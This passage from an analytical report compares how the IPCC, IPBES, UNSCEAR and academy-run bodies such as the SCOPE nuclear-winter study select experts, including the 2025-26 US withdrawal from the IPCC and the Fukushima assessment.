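Other evidence points to problems with working conditions that a colleague could mistake for incompetence. In Gay-Antaki and Liverman's survey of women authors, published in 2018, an African scientist described herself as qualified, confident and fluent in English, but said she "was never listened to". Less fluent speakers struggle to join a fast argument. Some authors lacked access to the journals they were supposed to assess, and when meetings moved online during the pandemic, poor connections cut a few off completely. Many coordinating lead authors from rich countries have a research assistant, but Hughes found no comparable funds for authors from poorer countries.

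The IPCC has begun to deal with the shortage of assistants. For the Seventh Assessment Report, the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation, is paying for early-career researchers from developing countries to support coordinating lead authors from those countries and their teams. More than 1,300 people applied. If this help changes who leads the chapters, that would suggest resources mattered more than ability.

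Corbera and colleagues (2016) and Hughes and Paterson (2017) studied who wrote Working Group III's part of the Fifth Assessment Report and found that economists dominated. They also identified a group who seemed to plan their careers and publications around the IPCC's cycle. Such people are useful because they know the literature and the procedures well. But they also write some of the papers that they later assess, and a bureau that values experience will tend to choose them again. A panel covering several hazards could also keep choosing the same people, with more serious effects if, for example, the experienced group were all climate modellers and the chapter concerned nuclear war.

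### The cap on outside nominations in the biodiversity platform

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) plays roughly the same role for nature as the IPCC does for climate, but its rules give governments more control over nominations. Governments nominate the members of its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which selects authors for its assessments. Unlike the IPCC, IPBES allows no more than a fifth of authors to be nominated by organisations other than governments, a rule usually summarised as 80/20.

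A cap of this kind would probably have changed little at the IPCC's scoping meeting. Only 30 of the 207 experts, or 14%, were nominated solely by observer organisations. Adding the 11 nominated only by bureau members brings the share to 20%, almost exactly the limit. The cap would have forced changes only if it also covered the 22 people with both kinds of nomination.

The cap matters more when governments overlook a whole field. On a panel of twelve, it would leave room for two members whom no government had nominated. If the focal points were all in environment ministries and nominated no specialists on nuclear strategy or laboratory safety, those two members would have to cover both subjects. Under the IPCC's rules, a panel's bureau could instead fill as many places as it needed from other lists, or choose people who were on no list. That freedom also protects scientists whose government's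 nomination process breaks down, as the American one did in 2025.

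## The United States' withdrawal from the climate panel in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, weeks before the IPCC asked for authors, the Trump administration ordered federal scientists to stop working on IPCC assessments. The United States then missed a session of the panel's member governments for the first time, and it nominated nobody for the Seventh Assessment Report. In January 2026 President Donald Trump announced that the country would leave the IPCC. Scientists at American institutions still hold about one in twelve places on the author teams, mainly because a group of universities nominated them.

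### From the stop-work order to the memorandum

The order first affected the technical support unit of Working Group III, the group on limiting climate change. NASA, the American space agency, provided the unit through a contract with a consulting firm. *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting* (Merner, 2025), an account by an observer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that nine of the unit's ten staff were American personnel. *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025) cites press reports that the staff kept their jobs but could do no IPCC work after 14 February. NASA ended the contract, and a spokesperson pointed to guidance to eliminate "non-essential consulting contracts".

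The order's scope is unclear. The Japan Times described it as covering government scientists taking part in IPCC assessments, but Gavin Schmidt, director of a NASA climate institute, wrote at the time that there was no blanket ban on American scientists working with the panel.

The IPCC session opened in Hangzhou, China, on 24 February without an American delegation. Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting* reports, citing a government official, that the administration had prevented the delegates from going. The meeting carried on much as usual. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, told Keating and her colleagues that about 60 member countries miss every session and that nobody in the room had mentioned the American absence. He had received no formal communication from Washington.

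Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and one of Working Group III's two co-chairs, was among those who stayed at home. NASA later abolished her post and dismissed her, but she remained co-chair. After the IPCC announced its authors in August 2025, Skea said he saw "no route to her leaving that role", as reported in Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. Governments had elected her to the bureau in 2023, and her place on it did not depend on her NASA job, so the American government could not remove her from it, although it could take away her salary and most of her staff.

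The United States could also decline to nominate anyone. The Global Change Research Program, a federal office, normally ran the search for American authors, and the government had nominated 250 people for one special report on cities. In 2025 the State Department cancelled the process. The United States then missed the next IPCC session, in Lima in October.

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on leaving 66 international bodies, after a review he had ordered eleven months earlier. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) counts 31 UN entities and 35 other organisations. They include the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American exit explains that the IPCC has no procedure for leaving. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, and a government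 that wants to leave can only stop attending, nominating and paying. The United States had already stopped all three in 2025, so the memorandum changed little in practice.

### Universities as a second route

Ten American universities, colleges and research institutes, including Princeton, Yale and Rutgers, formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC in March 2025. All were registered IPCC observers, so they could nominate authors. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a society of earth and space scientists, hosts the Alliance. According to AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025), researchers could nominate themselves through an online portal from 20 March. The IPCC's deadline was four weeks later.

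Margaret Leinen, then director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, said in UC San Diego's *New US Academic Alliance for IPCC Opens Critical Nomination Access* that her university joined the alliance when it learned that American scientists had no way to be nominated. That was not strictly true, since other observer organisations, bureau members and foreign governments could have nominated them. But a scientist would have had to find one of these sponsors alone, whereas the alliance's portal was open to anyone.

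The Alliance's members submitted 284 nominations in April, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*, although a later statement on the same page gives 282. The bureau does not seem to have penalised nominees for this unusual route. Skea told AFP that nearly 50 American authors, nominated by American observer organisations, had attended the first authors' meeting, near Paris in December 2025 (*To counter climate denial, UN scientists must be 'clear' about human role*, 2025). If the Alliance nominated them all, about 17% of its nominations succeeded, compared with 18% of all nominations worldwide. Others may have nominated a few of them, so the true rate could be lower.

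These authors also needed money for travel, which previous administrations had covered but this one did not. In the spring of 2025 one American scientist was ready to pay his own way, according to Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC Despite the Administration Pulling Out*. The AGU and the Alliance then raised money, and American philanthropies paid for those who went to Paris. The authors will need more funding, since the reports are not due until 2028 or 2029.

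### How many American authors the panel lost

In a 2025 count for Carbon Brief, Tandon found that 55 of the 664 authors, or 8%, were at American institutions. Shortly before the Hangzhou session, The Japan Times had reported that about 18% of IPCC authors were from the United States. Going by these figures, the American share appears to have more than halved when the government withdrew.

*How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023) found 699 American author entries among roughly 4,000, or about 18%, in six assessments and five special reports. The American share had already fallen from almost 30% in the first report, in 1990, to around 10% in the Sixth Assessment Report.

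The Sixth Assessment Report is therefore the better baseline. McSweeney (2018), in *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists*, counted 74 Americans among the report's 721 authors. The same share of 664 places would have been 68, about 13 more than the United States received. This comparison is uncertain because McSweeney listed authors by nationality and Tandon's later count went by workplace. Inside Climate News gives a lower figure of 46 American researchers, without explaining whether it counted by citizenship. If it did, the shortfall would be 22, and the estimates would range from about a fifth to a third of the expected number.

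Some of that loss would probably have happened anyway, since the American share had been falling for three decades. Pamela McElwee, the Rutgers professor who chairs the Alliance, does not attribute the drop only to the lack of federal support, and she welcomed the room it made for scientists from other countries. She also said that as many Americans were taking part as in the previous cycle, but none of these counts supports that. The Alliance's own total of "more than 70" includes committee members as well as authors and review editors.

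### What a government can withdraw

The number of authors is only one measure of the damage, because governments give an assessment panel at least five kinds of support, and the United States withdrew all five.

| What a government can withdraw | What the United States did | Did the Alliance replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | Nominated nobody after February 2025 | Largely |
| Its own employees | Ordered federal scientists to stop IPCC work | Hardly at all |
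| Staff units | Ended NASA's contract for Working Group III | No |
| Money | Paid the IPCC nothing in 2025 and stopped funding American authors' travel | Only the travel |
| Its vote | Sent no delegation to either session in 2025 | No |

The effect on federal employees is clearest at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency for weather, oceans and climate. In Tandon's 2023 analysis, NOAA had 44 entries over the years, more than any other institution. It had eight authors in the Sixth Assessment Report and has one in the Seventh. That author's entry notes a retirement date of 30 April 2025. The Alliance could have nominated NOAA's scientists but could not have given them permission to serve. Similarly, another nominator would not help Lucía Ferreira if she worked in her ministry's own crop laboratory, because her director could forbid her to accept. The need for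 an employer's permission would matter more on a panel that covered nuclear war, because many weapons experts work for governments.

Working Group III kept the Malaysian part of its support unit, based in the home country of its other co-chair, Joy Jacqueline Pereira. The IPCC announced the group's authors in August 2025 along with the other two groups', so the loss of the American staff did not visibly delay selection. The group was vulnerable because, as Skea explained, by IPCC custom the co-chair from a developed country is supposed to bring support for the unit. Electing an American had therefore tied the group's staff to an American agency. The panel that Bressler and Alstott propose would depend on its richer members in the same way.

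Carbon Brief calculates that the United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions to the IPCC since it was founded, or some $67 million. Philanthropic grants for American authors do not fill that gap. Authors from developing countries, who rely on the IPCC's trust fund for travel, are likely to feel the loss more than the Americans. Other countries made up the difference when the first Trump administration cut its contributions in 2017, but they have had more trouble doing so this time. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported in March that the American withdrawal had put the budget under significant pressure, and in October Skea suspended a session in Addis Ababa before governments had agreed on a budget for 2027. They had also failed to agree on dates for the reports, so American money was not the only difficulty. The session is due to resume online from 1 to 3 December (Bomzan,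 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

Responding to the memorandum on 8 January 2026, the IPCC stressed that participation stays open to all UN members "with or without a formal announcement". American delegates could therefore return for the approval of a report to which their government had contributed neither authors nor money. The climate scientist Robert Vautard told TRT World that every country has "a sort of veto", because the IPCC decides by consensus. When AFP asked Skea whether the United States might block the final report, he replied that approval had always been difficult and that governments had only once, in 1995, had to carry a summary over to another session. But a president who calls climate change a hoax may care less about reaching agreement than earlier governments did.

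A sixth loss would be American research. Benjamin Horton, who directs the Earth Observatory of Singapore, told The Japan Times that the IPCC "fails" without the United States, because the country collects more data and runs more climate models than the rest of the world combined. Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch climate researcher and former IPCC contributor, thought the panel would survive. Horton's argument is mainly about satellites, models and research budgets, which the IPCC cannot protect by changing how it chooses authors. If American agencies stop measuring something, the panel can only report that the data are missing.

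### Whether government nomination is fragile

Government nomination is arguably fragile, because one administration was able to close the national nomination route for the United States, the country with the most authors in the previous report. It needed nobody's consent and did not inform the IPCC. If only governments had been able to nominate experts, American scientists would have had to ask foreign governments to nominate them.

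Defenders of the IPCC's mixed system can reply that governments were not the only nominators. The panel kept at least two-thirds of the American authors it might have expected, and the universities organised the replacement in a few weeks under the existing rules. This reply is convincing on authorship, because the weakness lay in relying on a single nominator, which the IPCC did not do.

It is less clear how many other countries could do the same. The United States had ten institutions with observer status, a large scientific society to run the portal and rich foundations to pay for flights. Its universities were also free to act against the government's evident wishes. An African scientist who helped write the Sixth Assessment Report told Tandon that the national focal point never replied, so the scientist had to apply through an international observer organisation. The application succeeded,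 but the scientist had made it alone, and nobody knows how many colleagues gave up. Unresponsive focal points are an old problem in poorer countries, which mostly lack the resources the Americans used to solve it.

The American government's silence was also unusually easy to work around because it was total and public. If the State Department had kept the process open and nominated only scientists who agreed with the president, many researchers might not have looked for another route until after the deadline, and the bureau would have had an official American list to choose from.

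The result also depended on the climate panel having no cap on outside nominations. Under the IPBES rule, people nominated by organisations other than governments could have filled at most 132 of the 664 places. The nearly 50 Americans would have taken more than a third of these, leaving fewer for scientists whom other governments had overlooked. If the places had belonged to states, the universities could not have filled the American ones.

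## State delegations in the UN radiation committee

Seats in UNSCEAR belong to states. When the UN General Assembly created the committee in December 1955, it named fifteen countries and asked the government of each to designate one scientist as its representative, with alternates and consultants to help. Each government therefore nominates, selects and appoints its representative in a single decision, and its seat stays empty if it sends nobody.

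### Fifteen seats, then thirty-one

Eight countries had first proposed a committee of eleven. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955) summarises the debate. India's delegate, V. K. Krishna Menon, warned against creating an "oligarchy" in atomic energy and argued that countries with no commitments in the field might be the best judges of it. He also disliked the phrase "one scientist", because one person could not do the work alone and would have to choose colleagues himself, whereas governments normally choose their own delegations. Britain's delegate, Pierson Dixon, wanted a small body of eminent scientists and thought that alternates and consultants would give them enough help. He did not want geography to be the dominant consideration.

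Ecuador's delegate, speaking for Latin America, objected that the draft gave four seats to "Anglo-Saxon countries" and one to his region. He proposed adding Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico, and insisted that their scientists were as good as the others. All four were among the fifteen member states when the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955), without a vote. The Assembly has since added sixteen states in four rounds, listed in UNSCEAR's report on its May 2024 session, *Informe del Comité Científico de las Naciones Unidas* (2024).

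| Year | States added | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia (now Slovakia), Egypt, France, India, Japan, Mexico, Soviet Union (now Russia), Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | 15 |
| 1973 | Indonesia, Peru, Poland, Sudan, West Germany (now Germany) | 20 |
| 1986 | China | 21 |
| 2011 | Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain, Ukraine | 27 |
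| 2021 | Algeria, Iran, Norway, United Arab Emirates | 31 |

*Effects of atomic radiation* (2019), a resolution that the UN General Assembly passed in December 2018, sets out how a state can now join the committee. A government may write to the Secretary-General at any time, but he sends the Assembly a list of applicants only once every ten years. The first list was sent in 2017, and the next is due in 2027. In the year after the list, each applicant may send one scientist to the annual session as an observer, who must outline what expertise the country could contribute. The Assembly decides on membership in the fourth year.

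If Uruguay applied this month, it could send an observer in 2028 and take a seat in 2031. If it applied in 2028, it would have to wait for the 2037 list and could not join before 2041.

The Assembly's criteria for new members concern participation and cost. Applicants may consult a framework of criteria and indicators that the Secretary-General suggested in 2011. Before the Assembly decides, the committee advises it on whether the observers have taken a fair part in the work, so existing members help judge applicants. The Assembly also requires a full review of the finances and, where necessary, a stronger secretariat before any expansion. Algeria, Iran, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, which were already sending observers in 2018, went through this process together and became members in 2021.

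### How a draft becomes a report

The delegations meet in Vienna for about a week each year. According to the UN Information Service (2024), around 180 scientists from 30 member states and 10 international organisations attended the May 2024 session. They approved two long scientific reports, which the committee calls annexes, and checked the progress of several more.

One of the two dealt with second primary cancers, which are new cancers in people already treated for an earlier one. In 2019 the delegations endorsed a plan to study how often radiotherapy causes them. An expert group then searched the literature and combined the results of earlier studies. The group had 37 experts from 17 countries, four of whom acted as critical reviewers, plus four observers from international bodies. It rewrote its draft substantially after receiving many comments. In May 2024 the delegations went through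 the text, agreed on some changes and approved it for publication.

The committee then reports to the General Assembly, where diplomats in the Fourth Committee debate its work and pass a resolution each year. They commend the scientists and ask for further studies but do not edit the science. Government officials approve the IPCC's summaries, whereas in UNSCEAR the scientists who serve as government delegates approve the text. A state that wants to change a sentence therefore has to find a scientist willing to argue for the change in front of other specialists. That probably discourages crude interference, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether a change came from the evidence or from government pressure.

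Drafting and examining are less separate than they sound. UNSCEAR names nine scientific staff and consultants who helped to prepare the 2024 reports, and five of these names also appear in the delegations, three in the American one and two in the German one. An expert who knows the draft well is useful in the discussion, but if the delegations are supposed to check the consultants' work, some of these people were checking their own work.

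### The names on the delegation lists

The committee's lists for its 2019 to 2024 sessions contain about 270 names. South Korea sent 28 people, China 24, Germany 22 and France 19, together more than a third of the total. Pakistan sent two and Ukraine one. Each country has one seat, but a delegation of twenty can have a specialist for every chapter, while a lone delegate has to choose which chapters to read.

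Unlike IARC, the cancer agency, the committee prints delegates' names without their employers, though some employers are easy to identify. Sarah Baatout, the Belgian who became the committee's chair in 2024, works at her country's nuclear research centre. Vincent Holahan, who represented the United States, came from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Simon Bouffler, who represented Britain, came from the UK Health Security Agency. Gayle Woloschak, also in the American delegation, is a professor at Northwestern University.

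These employers are to be expected, since regulators, public laboratories and nuclear agencies hold much of the world's expertise on radiation, and a committee that excluded them would lose a lot of it. But a reader who wants to know how many delegates work for bodies that promote nuclear power has to look up each name. Printing the delegates' employers would take almost no effort and would help readers more than a general assurance that the members are independent.

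### Fallout and the founding of the committee

The historians Néstor Herran, Soraya Boudia and Toshihiro Higuchi have argued that governments created the committee partly to manage the politics of fallout from nuclear tests. The 1955 debate is good evidence for this. When the United States asked for the subject to be put on the agenda, its memorandum already stated that properly safeguarded testing was no threat to human health. Menon cited the Japanese fishermen harmed by fallout, and said that no dose was too small to cause mutations. The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, wanted the Assembly to respond to public demands for an end to test explosions. Britain opposed the amendments about weapons as out of place. It also opposed India's proposal that the committee collectively evaluate the reports it received, arguing that even geneticists in a single country could hardly agree.

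People from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, were also closely involved. Charles Dunham, who directed its Division of Biology and Medicine, helped get the resolution passed. Shields Warren, the US representative on the new committee, was vice chairman of the commission's advisory committee for biology and medicine, according to a commission attendance list (Atomic Energy Commission, 1955). The United States had therefore designated a scientist with a formal tie to the agency whose fallout he was to assess.

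This does not mean that the Americans controlled the result. Gioacchino Failla, who chaired the same advisory committee, worried that the UN body might become a political agency and undermine the private International Commission on Radiological Protection. The Soviet government also had political aims. When Dixon made the sound scientific point that genetic damage from fallout and from peaceful uses both deserved study, Kuznetsov answered that the two kinds of radiation were as unlike as a hurricane and a fan. The historians' claim convincingly explains why governments wanted a committee in 1955, but judging whether its reports can be trusted requires looking at the reports and at who uses them.

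Regulators use UNSCEAR's findings. In the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (2020), delegates recalled the view of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization that nobody could develop or maintain safety standards without the committee's work. The UN Information Service reported that an IAEA speaker told the 2021 session much the same. UNSCEAR cites the international Fundamental Safety Principles and the Basic Safety Standards as examples of standards that take account of its findings. Both have many international sponsors.

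This record shows that the reports are useful and that professionals trust them. It is weaker evidence of independence, because some of the delegates work for the regulators who use the reports. A fisherman who distrusted his country's nuclear regulator in 1955 would hardly have been reassured by its approval of a committee that included its own staff.

### The Fukushima assessment

Japan had a seat on the committee from the beginning. After a tsunami wrecked the country's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011, the committee decided to assess the radiation doses and their effects. Before it had finished, its chair told the Fourth Committee that preliminary findings indicated no health effects, according to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Resolution Endorsing Scientific Committee's Intention to Conclude Assessment*. At the same meeting, Japan's delegate praised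 the radiation committee's critical role.

In its full assessment, published in 2013, the committee worded this more carefully, saying that it expected no "discernible" increase in radiation-related disease among the public. Suppose that 100,000 people receive a small dose, and that about 35,000 of them would have developed cancer during their lives anyway. Chance alone would typically make that number vary by about 150 either way, so if the radiation caused 50 more cancers, a count of cases could not reveal them. Scientists could truthfully report that they expected no discernible increase and, if they had a reliable estimate of the risk from each unit of dose, that they expected the radiation to make 50 people ill.

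Critics, including the doctors' group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, argued that the committee had played down the harm and that its members were too close to countries with nuclear industries. Much of the later argument concerned thyroid cancer. Doctors screened children in Fukushima with sensitive ultrasound equipment and found many more cases than ordinary diagnosis would have found. The committee attributed the excess mainly to the screening, which finds small tumours that might never have caused symptoms. Its critics thought radiation was a more likely cause than the committee allowed.

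The low doses are the best evidence for the committee's view. In municipalities that the authorities never evacuated, UNSCEAR now estimates the yearly dose from the accident at between a few microsieverts and 0.3 millisieverts. Natural sources give the average person worldwide about 3 millisieverts a year. But doses were higher in the first months, and estimates for that period are less certain, so today's low doses don't settle the dispute about the children.

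The critics have reason to be concerned about the membership. Twenty-two of the 31 member states run nuclear power stations, compared with fewer than one in ten of the UN's other members, and their governments have an interest in how the public sees the risk. In the Fourth Committee's debate on the 2024 reports, India's delegate called the finding of low doses from nuclear power "very timely" in light of her country's plans for more reactors, according to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Considers Effects of Atomic Radiation*. This interest does not make the findings false, however, and countries with reactors also have most of the people who can measure what the reactors release.

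The committee reviewed the research published after 2013 and broadly confirmed its earlier conclusions. But delegations from largely the same states approved both reports, so the second could not reassure anyone who distrusted the first because of who produced it. Nothing in the Fukushima case shows that Japan or any other state distorted the result. Still, the committee could not point to its membership as proof of its independence. It had to rely on readers being willing to check its dose estimates, which few people living near the plant were able to do.

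### Depth, continuity and the people left out

Supporters can argue that state delegations give a panel technical depth and continuity, though they exclude most states and every scientist whom a member government dislikes. Both claims are partly right.

The committee has considerable technical depth. For its second report of 2024, on the public's exposure to radiation, the expert group had 57 members from 20 countries and used data from 61 countries. The committee raised its estimate of the average natural dose from 2.4 to 3.0 millisieverts a year, and explained that the increase reflected better methods and wider data, not necessarily more radiation. The figures for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from rock, now cover more than 60% of the world's population, up from less than 40%. Delegations deserve only part of the credit, since some of the experts and much of the data came from countries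 without a seat. The International Commission on Radiological Protection has comparable expertise without any state seats. National delegations probably help most by getting data from hospitals and nuclear plants at home and by persuading employers to release their staff.

The lists show less continuity. Over the six sessions from 2019 to 2024, 13 of the 31 countries had a single representative and the other 18 had between two and four. Some may have served side by side, but many delegations seem to have changed their leader at least once. It is useful that a state keeps its seat when a scientist retires, but the next scientist still has to learn the work.

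The committee also depends on its secretariat, where continuity has failed more than once. In 2018 the UN Environment Programme, which provides the staff, took so long to appoint a new secretary that the committee had to postpone its session. The delegations asked UN investigators to check that the recruitment was based on scientific qualifications. In 2024 a cash shortage at the UN left the committee with 60% of its non-staff budget, and 16 member states paid for their own delegates' travel. Three studies due to begin by 2024 had not started. The *EU Statement* from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) again urges the UN to finish recruiting for the secretariat.

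Some members have filled the funding gap with voluntary contributions. Argentina objected in the Fourth Committee that this money could affect the radiation committee's independence. The objection is reasonable, because a government could pay for the studies it prefers even though it has no more votes than any other.

Of the UN's 193 states, the 162 without a seat on the committee can contribute to its reports but cannot approve them. By the 2024 session, 112 countries had named a contact person to help collect data. In the year before it, the secretariat and the bureau recruited 30 more scientists, including some from Austria, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland, which have no seat. All four are rich European countries, however, and the committee's chair was still asking for more data from Africa, Latin America and Asia.

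The exclusion looks worst at the old test sites. The 2024 report on public exposure includes new estimates for the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear bombs, and for the Semipalatinsk region of Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested them. In many such places, doses just after the tests were far above natural levels, though continuing exposure is now mostly well below them. The United States and Russia have seats on the committee, but the Marshall Islands and Kazakhstan don't. Even if every number in the report is right, people there could reasonably ask why their countries had no part in approving the estimates when the countries that tested the bombs did.

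A government can keep a scientist it dislikes off its delegation, but she may still do some of the committee's work. Suppose Argentina left out an Argentine scientist who studies how crops take up radioactive caesium. An observer organisation or foreign academy could nominate her for the IPCC, but neither could appoint her to Argentina's delegation. The secretariat might still recruit her for an expert group, where she could draft a chapter. Argentina's delegates would then help decide whether to publish it, and she would have no vote.

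Governments can also press for limits on what the committee studies. All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea are members. According to the United Nations, Russia's delegate said in the debate on the 2024 reports that studying the radiological consequences of nuclear conflict would only "create pointless politicized discussions" for which the committee was not intended. The delegations had just marked radiation's effect on wildlife and ecosystems as the main new urgent topic. That choice fits the committee's ordinary work, and Russia's objection does not explain it. The General Assembly assigned the study of nuclear war's effects to a separate panel, whose members do not represent states.

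## Nomination by science academies and scientific unions

A committee of scientific unions recruited about 300 scientists to study the environmental effects of nuclear war, some forty years before the UN General Assembly created its panel on the effects of such a war. States had no seats in that study. Academies and unions have since proposed or chosen experts for several other bodies, on the theory that scientists pick one another on merit, without involvement from ministries.

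An academy elects its own members, usually for life, based on their research. A scientific union links the national societies of one discipline, such as astronomy or chemistry.

### The two networks and what they do

The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) is a network of some 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, with secretariats in Trieste and Washington. The International Science Council (ISC) is broader. Its 250 or so members include unions, academies, research councils and associations of young scientists, according to its *Activity and Achievement Report* (2025). The ISC grew out of a merger between the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) and a similar council for the social sciences.

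Both networks supply names to panels that others appoint. In late 2024 the International Science Council (ISC) sought experts to help the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which consists of seven independent scientists and six chief scientists of UN bodies. The ISC's *Call for nominations of experts and resources* (2024) covered five subjects, including the verification of AI and ways of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Member organisations could nominate people, and scientists with no link to a member could nominate themselves. Those selected would write short briefs and join round tables, but the call did not offer them seats on the board.

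The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) can nominate IPCC authors because it is an observer organisation. However, it recommends that applicants go through their government focal point, and says it may be able to help those who have no other suitable route (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025). This is reasonable advice for most scientists, but not for those whose own ministry dislikes them.

A network can also choose a panel jointly with a UN agency, as the International Science Council (ISC) did with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Their Foresight Expert Panel was to identify emerging environmental threats and opportunities and guide a global report in 2024. The ISC's *Call for nominations For experts to the UNEP-ISC Foresight Expert Panel* invited nominations from the council's members and partners and from UNEP's own expert communities by 3 March 2023. The two organisations planned to fill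 about 20 seats that month. Members would serve unpaid in a personal capacity for two or three days a month, and UNEP would cover their travel. The call gave governments no part in nominating or approving members.

UNEP and the ISC promised to give special attention to fields that environmental panels often lack, such as cognitive science and the humanities. They could do this because they saw all the candidates together, whereas a ministry that nominates a few people cannot tell which fields the other nominators have missed.

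Finally, academies can run an assessment themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention has no scientific advisory body, although its member states have discussed one for years. In 2023 and 2024 the IAP and the US National Academies tested a possible design for such a body. They held open-ended discussions online, then brought 38 invited experts from 32 countries to Trieste to discuss how AI might affect biosecurity. The organisers concluded that the design was feasible and valuable. They were judging their own trial, but they did recruit technical experts internationally on a subject that a cross-hazard panel would have to cover.

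### How an academy forms a study committee

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine have long run studies of this kind, mostly for federal agencies. The sponsor and the academies first agree on a written statement of task. Staff then ask academy members and outside specialists for names, and draw up a list that covers the fields the task requires. Candidates need not be elected members of an academy. The academies' leaders approve a provisional committee and post the names and short biographies online for about three weeks for public comment. At the first meeting the members discuss their interests and biases, and the leaders can change the committee afterwards.

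The committee hears evidence largely in public but deliberates in private. Outside experts review its draft, and the sponsor cannot edit the report.

During the comment period, an outsider who knows that a candidate advises a vaccine company can say so before the work begins. The IPCC, by contrast, announces its authors only after it has chosen them. But the American procedure still lets the sponsor influence the question. If an agency pays for a study of how to make a laboratory safer, the report will not address whether the country needs the laboratory.

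### The SCOPE study of nuclear war

ICSU had ten committees for subjects that crossed disciplines. One was the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), whose members were 36 national members and 18 unions and other scientific committees. In June 1982 SCOPE's general assembly concluded that the risk of nuclear war overshadowed all other hazards to humanity. In September ICSU asked for a report that would be "unemotional, nonpolitical, authoritative and readily understandable", according to SCOPE's *Foreword* to the study.

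A nine-member steering committee oversaw the recruitment of participants. Frederick Warner of the University of Essex chaired it, and the other members worked in France, Sweden, West Germany, India, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. One of them, the American geographer Gilbert White, had been SCOPE's president. In the US Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Gilbert F. White*, he recalled that organising the study took a year because SCOPE had decided not to go ahead without both American and Soviet scientists. This condition made the study more credible to both sides in the Cold War, but it also gave the Soviet government an effective veto over whether the study took place, because Soviet scientists could hardly have joined without its consent.

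The participants came from more than 30 countries and volunteered their time. They met in cities including New Delhi, Leningrad, Hiroshima, Caracas and Melbourne. Academies hosted many of the workshops, the Royal Society in London paid for the study's office, and five American foundations made major grants.

Recruitment through the unions also brought in government employees. In the physical-effects volume of *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues list their employers as an Australian government research agency, NASA, a Max Planck institute in West Germany, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. So a panel can include scientists from a weapons laboratory without giving their government a seat, provided the laboratory lets them take part.

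Nobody outside the military knew which targets would burn, and this might have stopped the work. Wherever they could, the scientists therefore started from a given mass of smoke in the atmosphere and calculated what would follow. These calculations did not depend on any particular war plan. However, the volumes give no single estimate of the consequences for people, and SCOPE described the likely reactions of societies as a special challenge for social scientists.

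SCOPE published its findings in September 1985. It concluded that smoke from a large nuclear war could drastically reduce light and temperature over large regions, and that the indirect effects could do more harm worldwide than the explosions. Countries that took no part in the war would also be at great risk. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Nuclear Winter’ Seen Killing More Than Atomic Blasts* (1985) reported that the resulting famine could kill billions of people.

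The study came under political attack even though states were not involved in it. According to *Modelling the Nuclear Winter* (2018), the abstract of a historian's conference talk, American authorities criticised the climate modelling from 1985, and the research faced "extensive smear campaigns". Some of the criticism was scientific, though. In 1986 the climate modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider calculated a milder cooling than the first nuclear winter studies had predicted.

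In *Nuclear Winter*, Thomas Malone wrote that a review had reaffirmed SCOPE's findings in 1988. Malone had sat on the steering committee, and Richard Turco and Georgy Golitsyn, who wrote the review, had both worked on SCOPE's first volume. Their review is useful as an update but is not an independent check.

SCOPE had asked for an international group of scientists to reappraise the findings periodically, but this did not happen regularly. The last comparable UN study before the new panel dates from 1988, according to Inter Press Service's *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). The academies of the G7 countries did return to the subject before the new panel existed, issuing their first statement on nuclear weapons, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why the World Needs a New UN Study* reports. But a statement takes much less work than an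 assessment. The unions had shown that they could find 300 volunteers once without a government mandate, but without that mandate nobody had a duty to repeat the exercise.

### The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases

ICSU named two of the six members of the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) named two each. The three organisations set up the group in July 1986, after a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, warned that the coming century could bring unprecedented warming. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, argues that the scientists at Villach had little new science to report but drew more urgent political conclusions from what they already knew.

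The members were Bert Bolin, Gordon Goodman, Kenneth Hare, Mohamed Kassas, Syukuro Manabe and Golitsyn. Nobody doubted their qualifications, but Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, found that the group had no budget and no specific list of questions to answer. It also did not have to report to governments, or even to the governing bodies of its three sponsors. One observer compared its members to private consultants for the sponsors' chiefs.

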